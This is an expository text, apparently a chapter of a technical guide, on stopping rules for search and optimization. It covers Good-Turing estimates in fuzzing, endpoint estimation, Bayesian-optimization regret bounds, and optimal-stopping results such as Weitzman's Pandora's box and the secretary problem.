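Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas use the number of distinct optima found but not how often each one was found. Suppose two agents each run 20 searches and find five optima. The first agent finds them 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 times, and the second finds them 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The formula gives both agents a 7.9% chance of finding a new optimum on the next search. Intuitively, the second agent has more left to find, because it found four of its five optima only once.

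The Good-Turing estimate uses this information. If $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in $n$ draws, the estimated chance that the next draw is of an unseen type is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The estimate is 5% for the first agent and 20% for the second. To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the $n$ draws at random. Its type is missing from the other draws exactly when that type occurs only once in the sample, which has probability $f_1/n$. Because the draws are independent, the one set aside is equivalent to a new draw after $n-1$ others.

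I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. The estimate needs no prior, but it can mislead in small samples. For example, if 20 searches find each of five optima four times, the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero.

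Software testers use the estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each path through the program's code as a type, as an ecologist treats each species. A path that crashes the program counts as a separate type, so if no crash has occurred yet, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new type.

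Böhme ran a fuzzer on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore about 7 in a million per input, which meant an expected wait of about a minute and a half. After 24 hours it had run 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. Someone judging by the time since the last discovery would have concluded that new paths were becoming easier to find, because the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but had found a new path just 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark.

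Estimating how many paths exist is harder. Böhme used a formula from ecology that adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of types found, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of types that occurred exactly once and exactly twice. The estimate was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, which implied that the fuzzer had found 98% of them by then. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so at 24 hours it had found at most 95% of all paths.

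Good-Turing can also keep a tester working far too long. One input usually runs many pieces of code, and an input that reaches a new part of the program may run hundreds of them for the first time. When each piece counts as a type, the estimate can jump above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached. An input that reaches 1,000 new pieces then adds one to the count instead of 1,000.

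Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each estimate. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. Their estimate reached that threshold after 7.2 minutes, and Good-Turing after almost six hours. Both methods did badly on a network library called libpcap, where the true chance fell below a much lower threshold after 1.6 minutes, but their estimate took more than nine hours to reach it and Good-Turing took thirteen. In four programs where they measured the chance of finding a bug, even the better estimate was typically about 40 to 350 times too high, because most new code contains no bug.

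A new type of solution is often worse than the best one the agent has found, so the Good-Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next draw is a better solution of a new type. It doesn't cover better versions of types the agent has already seen.

The estimate also depends on who or what does the sampling. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people who test software before its release. If each report is a random encounter between a user and a defect, $f_1/n$ estimates how often future users will meet a defect that the testers missed. A fuzzer's estimate can't measure this rate, because people don't use software by feeding it random inputs.

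Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but their simulations show that this is true only on average. With 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true chance in 47% of the samples. A developer who needs a guarantee for one release has to add a margin to the estimate.

*NOVA* (2026) notes that when an AI model proposes the solutions, Good-Turing estimates the probability that the current generator's next sample will be new, and that some new samples may be invalid. Ran and colleagues studied generators that had collapsed onto two or three design ideas. If an agent counted design ideas as types, its estimate for such a generator would be very low. The agent would be wrong to conclude that no other ideas exist, even though the estimate would be accurate for that generator.

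### Estimating the best possible value

Counting types gives no information about how good the unseen ones are. Betrò and Schoen (1987), in *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation*, therefore based their stopping rules for Multistart on the values of the optima found. Another approach is to extrapolate from the few best draws to the best value the agent could ever draw, the endpoint of the distribution. Robson and Whitlock proposed a simple way to do this in 1964.

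Suppose an agent tries random settings of a chemical process. The two lowest costs it has seen are $124 and $126 per tonne, so the gap between them is $2. Assume that random costs are spread evenly just above the lowest possible cost:

1. The best draw is then equally likely to lie anywhere between the lowest possible cost and the second-best draw.
2. There is an even chance that it lies in the lower half of that range, in which case the headroom is at most one gap. This suggests a minimum of about $122.
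3. With 95% confidence, the best draw lies in the lowest 95% of the range. The headroom is then at most 95/5 = 19 gaps, or $38, so the minimum is at least $86.

The gap between the estimate of $122 and the limit of $86 shows how little the agent can learn from two numbers. If $124 is already a good result, the agent can't tell from this calculation whether it can still gain $2 or $30.

The even spread is also a strong assumption, and the number of variables affects whether it is reasonable. L. de Haan's *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981) deals with uniform random draws from a function that has a single minimum point. Near the minimum of a typical smooth function, the value rises with the square of the distance. With $d$ variables, the share of settings within a small amount $t$ of the minimum value is then proportional to $t^{d/2}$. The same reasoning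 as before shows that with 95% confidence

$$\text{headroom}\le\frac{\text{gap}}{0.95^{-2/d}-1}.$$

For two variables this gives 19 gaps again. The other results for a gap of $2 are very different:

| Variables | Headroom is at most | Minimum cost is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.50 | $105.50 |
| 2 | $38 | $86 |
| 10 | $194 | below zero |

With ten variables the limit is useless, because very few random settings are close to the minimum and even the best draw may be far from it. The agent could use more than its two lowest values. Hall and Wang (1999), in *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods*, give a method that produces exact intervals from a small number of extreme values. The agent could also estimate the shape of the tail from the data, but sometimes the data don't determine an end. *Estimation of the Finite Right Endpoint in the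 Gumbel Domain* describes this problem in a study of ultimate records in athletics, where the researchers gave no estimate for some events because the estimated tail shape was too close to the boundary between tails with and without a finite end.

All these methods assume that the tail continues smoothly beyond the best draws. Suppose one setting in a thousand starts a different reaction that costs $60 per tonne. An agent that makes 100 draws has a 90% chance of missing it. If it does, the two lowest costs come from the ordinary reaction, and the limit of $86 applies only to that reaction. No analysis of the values alone can reveal the cheaper reaction, for the same reason that measured values can't rule out a hidden dip.

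Despite these weaknesses, endpoint estimates can be useful when the agent has few variables and good reason to expect a smooth objective. In *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, De Carvalho considers confidence intervals for the endpoint a major and often neglected advantage of random search. Even a wide interval shows the user how uncertain the remaining room for improvement is, which the agent's best value alone does not.

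### When the draws are not independent

Most practical searches are adaptive, meaning they use earlier results to choose later trials. This usually makes them better at finding improvements, but it invalidates the calculations above. After 100 trials, the ranking formula gives a 9% chance of a new best in the next 10. An agent that slightly improves its best result on almost every trial has a much higher chance, while an agent stuck at a local optimum may have none.

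Endpoint estimates can be even more misleading. The record-matching agent changes one thing at a time, so many of its recent trials are close variants of the incumbent. Suppose the two fastest take 12.40 and 12.41 seconds. With a gap of 0.01 seconds, the two-variable formula would limit the headroom to 0.19 seconds, although a version 3.4 seconds faster exists. The gap is small because the agent keeps testing similar programs, not because those programs are close to the optimum.

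The errors can be very large for adaptive fuzzers. A greybox fuzzer keeps every input that reaches new code and generates later inputs by changing the ones it has kept, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimates designed for independent inputs greatly underestimate the remaining risk. A tester who relies on them may stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

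The existing corrections are still crude. One restarts the count each time the fuzzer keeps a new input. In Lee and Böhme's tests on the same eight programs, it underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another combines separate estimates for each input the fuzzer has kept. It overestimated the chance by a factor of about 70, and Lee and Böhme's improved version did so by a factor of about 30. Overestimates are safer for a tester who fears missing a bug, but they would keep an optimizing agent searching long after it should have stopped.

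A recent proposal is to wait until the number of types seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that adaptation has little effect by then. Böhme's run on libjpeg-turbo had not reached this point after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the proposal by comparing adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones, and by using artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known.

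An optimizing agent can get around the problem by treating a whole run as one draw. If it starts 20 adaptive runs from scratch and shares no results between them, the 20 final values are independent draws, however adaptive each run was internally. The ranking formula then applies to runs, so five more would have a 20% chance of beating the best of the first 20, or less if ties are possible. The drawback is that the agent can't use what it finds in one run to improve another. If all the runs use the same model and instructions, the 20% applies only to further runs that also use them, and a different model might do much better or worse.

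## Stopping rules from a probabilistic model of the objective

The sampling formulas in the previous section fail when an agent uses earlier results to choose later trials. A probabilistic model of the objective avoids this problem. It assigns probabilities to the possible objective functions given the trials so far, and if the model is right, those probabilities hold however the agent chose its trials. The usual method is Bayesian optimization, which people use when each trial takes a lot of time or money, for example to find new chemicals or to choose the settings of a machine-learning program.

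### A mean and an uncertainty at every point

Suppose an agent adjusts the temperature of a chemical process to raise its yield. It models the yield with a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of temperatures follow a joint normal distribution. To keep the numbers simple, rescale the yield so that before any trial its value at each temperature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values at nearby temperatures are strongly correlated, and the correlation $k$ fades with distance. If the agent measures a value $y$ at one temperature, without noise, its prediction at another temperature has

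$$\text{mean}=k\,y,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{1-k^2}.$$

A common choice is $k=e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where $r$ is the distance between the two temperatures and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change. The standard deviation ten degrees from the trial is 0.80 if the length scale is 10 degrees, but only 0.32 if it is 30 degrees. An agent that assumes a smoother function is therefore much more certain about temperatures it has never tried.

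The formula for the standard deviation doesn't include the measured value $y$, so a surprising result can make the agent less sure only if the agent re-estimates the length scale and other parameters from the data, as agents usually do.

With more trials, the formulas combine all the results, but the idea is the same. The agent then picks a new trial where the mean is high or the uncertainty is large, runs it, and updates the model.

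### Regret

Researchers in this field call the headroom "simple regret". If $f^*$ is the best attainable value and $f(\hat x)$ is the value of the solution the agent returns, the regret is $f^*-f(\hat x)$. The agent can't measure it, but the model gives it a probability distribution. A user can therefore choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$ and ask for a solution with

$$P\big(f^*-f(\hat x)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

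With $\varepsilon=1$ percentage point of yield and $\delta=0.05$, the agent may stop when it is 95% sure that no temperature would raise the yield by more than one point. That conclusion is weaker than "nothing better exists" but much stronger than "the next trial will probably not help".

Few users stop this way in practice. In *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization*, Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues (2025) write that when to stop is an open question and that the most common answer is a fixed budget.

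### Small expected improvement

The simplest model-based rule stops when no single trial has much to offer. Let $v$ be the number of standard deviations by which the mean at an untried point falls short of the incumbent's value. The expected improvement from trying that point, counting a worse result as zero, is

$$\sigma\,\big[\phi(v)-v\,\Phi(-v)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at the point, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The agent stops when the largest expected improvement anywhere falls below a threshold.

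*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that if the regret and the model's errors and uncertainty all shrink to zero, so does the expected improvement, and the rule eventually ends the search. But the expected improvement can also be small when the regret is large. *Optimization, fast and slow* (2018) makes a related objection to two criteria from a brain-imaging study. Both criteria depend only on the incumbent and the proposed next trial, so one cautious step can end a search while whole regions remain unexplored.

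The threshold is also hard to choose unless the user knows what a trial costs. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) extends the rule to account for that cost.

### The gap between confidence limits

*Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead puts an upper limit on the regret itself. At each point, the upper and lower confidence limits are the model's mean plus and minus $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations. If all these limits hold, $f^*$ can't exceed the highest upper limit anywhere, and the best solution tried so far can't be worse than the highest lower limit among the points tried. The regret is then at most the difference between these two limits, and the agent stops when that difference is small enough.

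They also suggest a threshold for tuning machine-learning programs. The agent can measure a program's error only on a limited set of examples, so its objective is an estimate of the error on new data. Once the possible regret is smaller than the standard error of that estimate, further gains on the objective may not carry over to new data. In some of their experiments, stopping early gave a lower error on new data than using the whole budget.

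The table shows average results on 19 datasets for two kinds of program, random forests and XGBoost, compared with the full 200 trials.

| Stopping rule | Random forest: time saved / error increase | XGBoost: time saved / error increase |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement in 10 trials | 84% / 3.1% | 84% / 5.1% |
| No improvement in 50 trials | 50% / 1.5% | 50% / 2.1% |
| Expected improvement below about $10^{-16}$ | 89% / 5.2% | 72% / 4.5% |
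| Gap rule, standard threshold | 32% / 0.4% | 14% / 0.3% |
| Gap rule, looser threshold | 58% / 1.3% | 22% / 0.6% |

The expected-improvement rule stopped far too early, even with a threshold that looks extremely strict. The gap rule preserved quality best, mostly because it stopped later. On random forests, its looser version was only slightly better than stopping after 50 trials without improvement, which needs no model.

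In a separate test on neural networks, Makarova and colleagues knew the true optimum, so they could check the regret. With a tolerance of 0.01, all 200 runs stopped early, and 20% of them had a regret above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 112 runs stopped early, and 11% of those had a regret above the tolerance.

### Simulating the objective

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, estimates the probability in the $\varepsilon$-$\delta$ target directly:

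1. Draw a complete function at random from the model, given the results so far.
2. Find the function's best value and check whether the incumbent is within $\varepsilon$ of it.
3. Repeat with new functions, and stop the search if the share of successes is clearly high enough.

A limited number of simulations can mislead the agent, so Wilson reserves part of $\delta$ for that error and divides it among all the times the agent checks the rule.

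If noise leaves the incumbent's value uncertain by two points either way, the gap rule counts that uncertainty as possible regret, even if the incumbent is almost certainly the best point. Simulation corrects this weakness. In Wilson's tests on functions drawn from a known model with substantial noise, the gap rule typically used the whole budget, while the simulation rule stopped less than halfway through.

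Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and that the solution meets the target "under the model". The proof assumes that the trials would eventually come arbitrarily close to every allowed point, the same condition that Baritompa and Stephens found unavoidable for deterministic searches. When the agent knew the true model, 96% to 100% of runs succeeded, against a target of 95%. Most of the effort went into verifying the solution. With six variables and little noise, the median run had a good enough solution after 40 trials but stopped only after 134.

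### Three untried settings

These rules can give different answers on the same data. Suppose the incumbent has a yield of exactly 80%, and only settings A, B and C remain untried. The agent will accept a 5% risk that its regret exceeds one percentage point, and it sets confidence limits two standard deviations from the mean.

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper limit | Chance of exceeding 81 |
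|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 80.6 | 0.6% |
| B | 77 | 2 | 0.06 | 81 | 2.3% |
| C | 71 | 6 | 0.18 | 83 | 4.8% |

An expected-improvement rule with a threshold of 0.2 stops here. The gap rule continues, because the highest upper limit is three points above the incumbent. If the three values are independent, the simulation rule continues too, because the chance that at least one setting exceeds 81 is 7.5%.

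Now suppose the three values rise and fall together, so that each is always the same number of standard deviations from its mean. A and B can then exceed 81 only when C does, so the overall chance drops to 4.8% and the simulation rule stops. The other two rules give the same decisions as before, because they use each setting's mean and standard deviation separately.

The expected-improvement rule also evaluates settings one at a time, so it doesn't account for the combined chance that at least one of several unlikely settings is better. It is better suited to deciding whether one more trial is worthwhile than whether a better setting exists.

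### A bound from how the agent searches

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, derive a stopping rule for agents that always try the point with the highest upper confidence limit. They start from a bound that Srinivas and colleagues published in 2009:

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence limits hold wherever the proof needs them.
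2. The agent tries the point $x$ with the highest upper limit, so the best attainable value is at most $\mu(x)+\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation.
3. The value at $x$ is at least $\mu(x)-\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(x)$.
4. Subtracting, the regret at $x$ is at most $2\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(x)$.

The proof applies the upper limits on a finite grid that becomes finer with each trial. At trial $t$, the function can differ by up to $1/t^2$ between a point and its nearest grid point, so the full bound is

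$$2\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(x)+\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

The agent stops when this bound falls below $\varepsilon$. The bound is conservative because it limits the regret of the latest trial, which may be much worse than the incumbent. In the example above, the agent would try C next. Even with $\sqrt\beta=2$, the first term is $2\times2\times6=24$ points, although the gap rule already limits the incumbent's regret to three points.

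Wang and colleagues tighten the bound mainly by using a smaller multiplier, $\sqrt\eta$, for the lower limit. The upper limit must hold across the whole grid because nobody knows where the best point is, but the lower limit must hold only at the point the agent is about to try. They also subtract a small term, since noise leaves some uncertainty at every point, and use a computer to find the division of the allowed risk and the grid spacing that minimize the bound. In one example with four variables at trial 20, $\sqrt\beta$ is 10.2 and $\sqrt\eta$ is 3.7. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the bound falls from about 0.20 to 0.14.

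The guarantee holds for all trials at once, so the agent can check it after every trial. But it assumes that the objective is a random draw from exactly the Gaussian process the agent uses, that the noise is independent and normal with a known variance, and that very steep slopes are improbable.

### How often the guarantee held

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 14 problems, with 50 runs per problem and a target success rate of 95%. The table gives the average trial at which each rule stopped, with the success rate in brackets. The third column shows when the search first found a good enough solution.

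| Problem | Budget | Good enough at | Wang and colleagues | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 2 variables, model known | 128 | 6 | 77 (100%) | 6 (98%) |
| Random functions, 6 variables, model known | 512 | 10 | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) |
| Random functions, 6 variables, parameters estimated | 512 | 17 | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) |
| Levy test function, 4 variables | 96 | 56 | 49 (42%) | 46 (42%) |
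| Tuning a random forest, 5 variables | 128 | 25 | 57 (78%) | 15 (62%) |

The new rule had an average success rate of 83.7%, the highest of the practical rules compared but well below the target. That average includes four problems where the agent knew the true model and every run succeeded. On the other ten problems, which are closer to real use, the average was 77%.

The rule saved little where its guarantee applied. With six variables and a known model, it triggered in only 12 of 50 runs at the lower noise level and one of 50 at the higher level. With the older bound it never triggered, so tightening the bound helped, but not enough to make the rule efficient. The large savings came on problems where the agent had to estimate the model, and many of those stops were premature.

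Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 didn't solve the problem. At most 1% of runs should then fail, but 22% failed on Branin, a standard test function with two variables. The parameter $\delta$ limits the probability of failure only if the model is correct.

### How a wrong model makes the agent sure too soon

Misjudging the function's smoothness is the best-documented cause. On a standard test function with six variables, Wilson found that 33% of runs overestimated the smoothness and settled on a local minimum of −3.20 when the true minimum was −3.32. The tolerance was 0.1, so a slightly larger one would have made nearly all of these runs successes, but the agent had no way of knowing that its error would be so small.

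Bayesian optimization can also make its own model worse. Li and Luo (2026) point out in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* that the agent tends to concentrate its trials near the incumbent and repeatedly refits the model to this uneven sample. The model can then understate its errors in the region that guides the next decision. Underestimating the noise has a similar effect, because the agent treats lucky or unlucky measurements as more informative than they are.

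An error in the assumed mean matters most at settings far from any trial, where the prediction reverts to that mean. If the agent assumes an average yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, it gives a remote setting a 0.4% chance of exceeding 81%. If the true average is 70%, the chance is 8.5%, about twenty times higher.

Wang and colleagues deliberately tested their rule on two-variable functions that were rougher than the model assumed, and all 200 runs succeeded. But these problems were easy. Wilson's rule succeeded in about 95% of runs after six or seven trials, while the new rule ran for 56 to 100 trials on average. The test therefore shows only that extra trials can make up for a wrong model on an easy problem.

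### Repairs and their limits

*Automatically Stopping Bayesian Optimization under Uncertain Surrogate Model Means* (He, Koppel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the model's mean is wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, the method extends Wilson's rule by drawing the parameters of the mean at random from their probable values, so that the simulations don't all rely on a single estimate. In the yield example, an agent that considers averages of 60% and 70% equally likely gives the remote setting a 4.4% chance of exceeding 81%. The method works only if the agent considers the right kind of mean, and it doesn't correct errors in the model's assumptions about smoothness or noise.

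Li and Luo's method makes the agent learn less from each result. For normally distributed noise, this is equivalent to dividing the assumed noise variance by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The agent lowers $\alpha$ when its prediction errors are larger than the model implies. Li and Luo designed the method to improve the search, not to justify stopping, and they have not proved a regret bound for the version that adjusts $\alpha$ during the search.

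Extra noise also compensates poorly for a wrong length scale. In the temperature example, the true length scale is 10 degrees, the agent assumes 30, and the noise variance is 0.01. Ten degrees from the trial, the standard deviation should be 0.80, but the agent calculates 0.34. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ raises the agent's value only to 0.43.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) widens the confidence limits by a term for the model's error. The wider limits are valid if the true objective is everywhere within a known amount of some function that fits the model's assumptions. The agent still needs a way to determine that amount.

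The agent can't detect a dip hidden between its trials from the trials alone, because a function with the dip produces the same data as one without it, and therefore the same estimated length scale, prediction errors and value of $\alpha$. Any repair based on these data will treat both functions the same way. If the agent stops on one, it will also stop on the other, and at most one of those stops may be justified.

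Protection has to come from the agent's assumptions before the search. Wilson recommends assumptions that favour shorter length scales and larger variation, together with a large fixed limit on the number of trials in case the rule never triggers. But shorter length scales can require a very large number of trials. If each of six variables spans ten length scales, a regular grid that comes within one length scale of every value of every variable needs $5^6=15{,}625$ trials. An agent limited to a few hundred trials must assume a smoother function or accept that it can't rule out a better solution.

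## When further search is not worth its cost

Most of the rules in the previous section estimate the probability that a much better solution exists. An agent may also be right to stop when it is certain that such a solution exists, if finding it would take more resources than it is worth. The agent can use optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory, to determine when this is the case, but it must express the resources used by a trial in the same units as the objective.

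### The reservation value

Suppose each trial costs $c$ and returns a random value $X$ from a known distribution, and the agent keeps its incumbent whatever later trials return. If the incumbent is worth $z$, one more trial adds $X-z$ when $X$ is higher and nothing otherwise. The reservation value is the $z$ at which this gain is, on average, worth exactly the cost:

$$c=E\big[\max(X-z,\,0)\big].$$

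If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a draw beats the current best value $z$ with probability $1-z$, and when it does, the average gain is $(1-z)/2$. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore $(1-z)^2/2$. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the expected gain equals the cost when $z = 0.8$, which is the reservation value.

An agent with an incumbent of 0.81 should therefore stop. Better values exist, and 20 more draws would find one with a probability of 98.5%, but those draws would cost 0.40 and raise the incumbent by only 0.14 on average. The agent can conclude that further search is not worth its cost, but not that nothing better exists or that the search would fail to find it.

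An agent that follows this rule from the start makes five draws on average, pays 0.10 for them and ends with an average value of 0.90. Its net gain is 0.80, the same as the reservation value. If the price per draw falls to a quarter of its original level, the reservation value rises to 0.9 and the average number of draws doubles.

The length of a plateau doesn't affect the decision as long as the agent knows the distribution. With an incumbent of 0.79, it should draw again whether its last improvement came one draw ago or 50, and whether it can make 5 more draws or 5,000. In practice, though, 50 draws below 0.8 would have a probability of about 1 in 70,000, so the agent should suspect that it is wrong about the distribution.

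### Options that differ

An agent can usually choose between different things to try. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which the options are independent, each has its own cost and a known distribution of payoffs, and the agent uses only the best one it finds. His example is an organization that can develop two technologies for making the same product. The table leaves out the delays and interest in his version.

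| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |
| Expected savings minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

Each reservation value solves the same equation as before, which for omega is $0.2\times(240-140)=20$. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is always to try the option with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when the best result found so far exceeds the reservation value of every option left.

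The organization should therefore start with omega, although alpha costs less, has a higher expected value and never fails completely. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. If the organization starts with alpha, it should try omega afterwards whatever the result, and so pays for both. If it starts with omega, there is a one-in-five chance of a saving so large that alpha is no longer worth developing. Avoiding alpha's cost of 15 one time in five saves 3 on average, which accounts for the difference. With Weitzman's delays and an interest rate of 10% per period, starting with omega is still better, at 56.3 compared with 55.9.

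No other strategy can do better than 78. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which each option is free to try but its payoff is capped at its reservation value. By the definition of the reservation value, the cap lowers the option's average payoff by the cost of trying it. The expected value of the highest capped payoff is an upper limit for every strategy. Here it is $0.2\times140+0.8\times(0.5\times55+0.5\times70)=78$, which Weitzman's rule attains.

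If an option either pays $R$ with probability $p$ or fails, its reservation value is $R-c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of trying it, provided it is worth trying. Suppose the record-matching agent can tune its sorted-list program for $10, with a 50% chance of saving the company $100, or try a hash table for $60, with a 10% chance of saving $1,000. The company will use only one of the two versions. Both attempts have an expected net gain of $40, but their reservation values are $80 and $400, so the agent should try the hash table first. It should try the hash table even if it has already tuned the program and saved $100, but an agent that attempts only likely improvements would never do so.

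Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, it doesn't cover running several trials in parallel or abandoning a project halfway. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more general reservation value still gives the best strategy when an agent can test each option in stages and pause between them. But this holds only if the options are independent. If one option's results carry information about another, two problems can look identical when each option is considered separately and still require different first trials.

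### Why the 37% rule does not apply

The best-known result about stopping comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and can rank each one only against those already seen. After each interview, the employer must hire the applicant or lose them for good. To maximize the chance of hiring the best one, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all the earlier ones. With many applicants, this succeeds about 37% of the time. Psychologists have used the problem to study when people stop searching.

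An optimizing agent can return to solutions it has passed over. If trials use no resources, it can run them all and always choose the best. The 37% rule guards against letting the best option go, a risk this agent doesn't face.

The 37% rule also does not account for the cost of searching or the size of the gain. Suppose an agent can make up to 100 uniform draws at 0.02 each. Under the 37% rule it would make at least 38 draws, costing 0.76 or more, so it could net at most 0.24. Using the reservation value, it would net 0.80 on average. Even without costs or recall, the 37% figure applies only when the employer wants nothing but the best applicant. An employer who wants the highest expected quality in the person hired should start accepting after about ten of 100 applicants, if quality is uniformly distributed.

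### When a good result is a reason to continue

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the distribution of results. If it doesn't, each result also changes what it expects from the next trial, so a better result can be a reason to continue.

Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that someone has already optimized a program. If so, every trial would save $50. If not, each trial would save either $60 or $200, with equal probability. Only the largest saving counts, and each trial costs $10. If the first trial saves $50, the agent knows that the program is optimized and stops. If it saves $60, the program is not optimized, and another trial has an even chance of saving $140 more, so the agent should continue. No fixed reservation value could produce this behavior, because one that stopped the agent at $50 would also stop it at $60.

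Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, found the same possibility among shoppers, who may accept one price but reject a lower one. More often, disappointing results make a searcher less demanding. In Rothschild's model, shoppers who keep finding high prices start to accept prices they would have refused earlier, and after a finite number of stores they accept any price.

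Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, identified a condition under which Weitzman's rule still works when the agent recalculates reservation values after every trial. An option's new reservation value must be no higher than the larger of its old value and the latest result. A good result may raise the reservation value, but not so much that the agent continues when that result would have been enough to stop under the old value. In the example above, a saving of $60 raises the reservation value from $160 to $180, so the condition fails. It holds for several common ways of learning, including Bayesian learning from a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding each result to a tally of imaginary earlier ones.

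When a searcher learns as it goes, the length of a plateau also matters. In one of Adam's examples, each box costs 0.1 to open and contains either 1 or nothing. Red boxes contain 1 half the time and green boxes 30% of the time. The searcher starts with the correct probabilities but moves its estimates towards the frequencies it observes. After failing with four red boxes and two green ones, it estimates a 10% chance of success for either colour, so the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost, and it stops. A searcher that knew the true probabilities would continue. These failures have only a 3% chance of occurring, and the learner stops because it gives so little weight to its initial beliefs.

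Adam's result requires that opening a box of one colour reveals nothing about boxes of other colours. An optimizing agent's options rarely divide into such independent groups, because one failed edit often gives information about the next. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the options' values are correlated and the agent knows them only from samples, it can need exponentially many samples to come roughly close to the best adaptive strategy.

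Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Robust Sequential Search*, derive stopping rules for an agent that doesn't know the distribution it is drawing from. The draws are independent, and their value shrinks with waiting. The rules guarantee at least a quarter of what the best strategy would earn, whatever the distribution and whatever the agent has seen so far. If values have a known maximum and the agent starts with a fallback worth more than a sixth of it, the guarantee rises above two thirds. Under these rules the agent stops at random, with a probability that increases with the best value found so far, and does not use earlier results to predict later ones.

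### Looking one step ahead

The reservation value is found by comparing stopping now with making exactly one more trial. This comparison leaves out any value a trial might have because of what it allows the agent to do afterwards. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's online textbook on optimal stopping, explains when looking one trial ahead is enough.

If one more trial is worth its cost, then continuing is certainly right, since the agent can always stop afterwards. The difficulty is with decisions to stop. These are also right if the problem is monotone, meaning that once another trial isn't worth its cost, no later trial will be either, whatever happens. For a limited number of trials, the proof works backwards:

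1. Suppose the agent has reached a point where one more trial isn't worthwhile. Because the problem is monotone, the very last trial won't be worthwhile either.
2. The agent would therefore stop before the last trial, so the trial before it can't be worth making for the sake of what follows. It isn't worthwhile on its own, so the agent would skip it too.
3. The same argument applies to every earlier trial, back to the present one.

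The result needs an extra condition when the number of trials is unlimited, but that condition usually holds. Search from a known distribution is monotone because the best option found so far never gets worse and the reservation value never changes. Adam's condition makes search monotone for an agent that learns about the distribution as it searches.

The record-matching program isn't monotone if each edit counts as a step. Adding the hash table takes five edits, and the first four don't improve the program, so an agent that looks only one edit ahead will never start. If the agent treats the whole rewrite as one option with a cost and a chance of success, Weitzman's rule handles it correctly. Choosing larger steps is therefore part of the remedy for looking only one step ahead.

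Looking two steps ahead doesn't always help. In one of the chapter's examples, an agent pays a small fee per observation to estimate an average rate. If it looks only one or two observations ahead, it will conclude that it should stop immediately. But a plan to make one observation and then, depending on the result, either stop or make 40 more is worth its cost.

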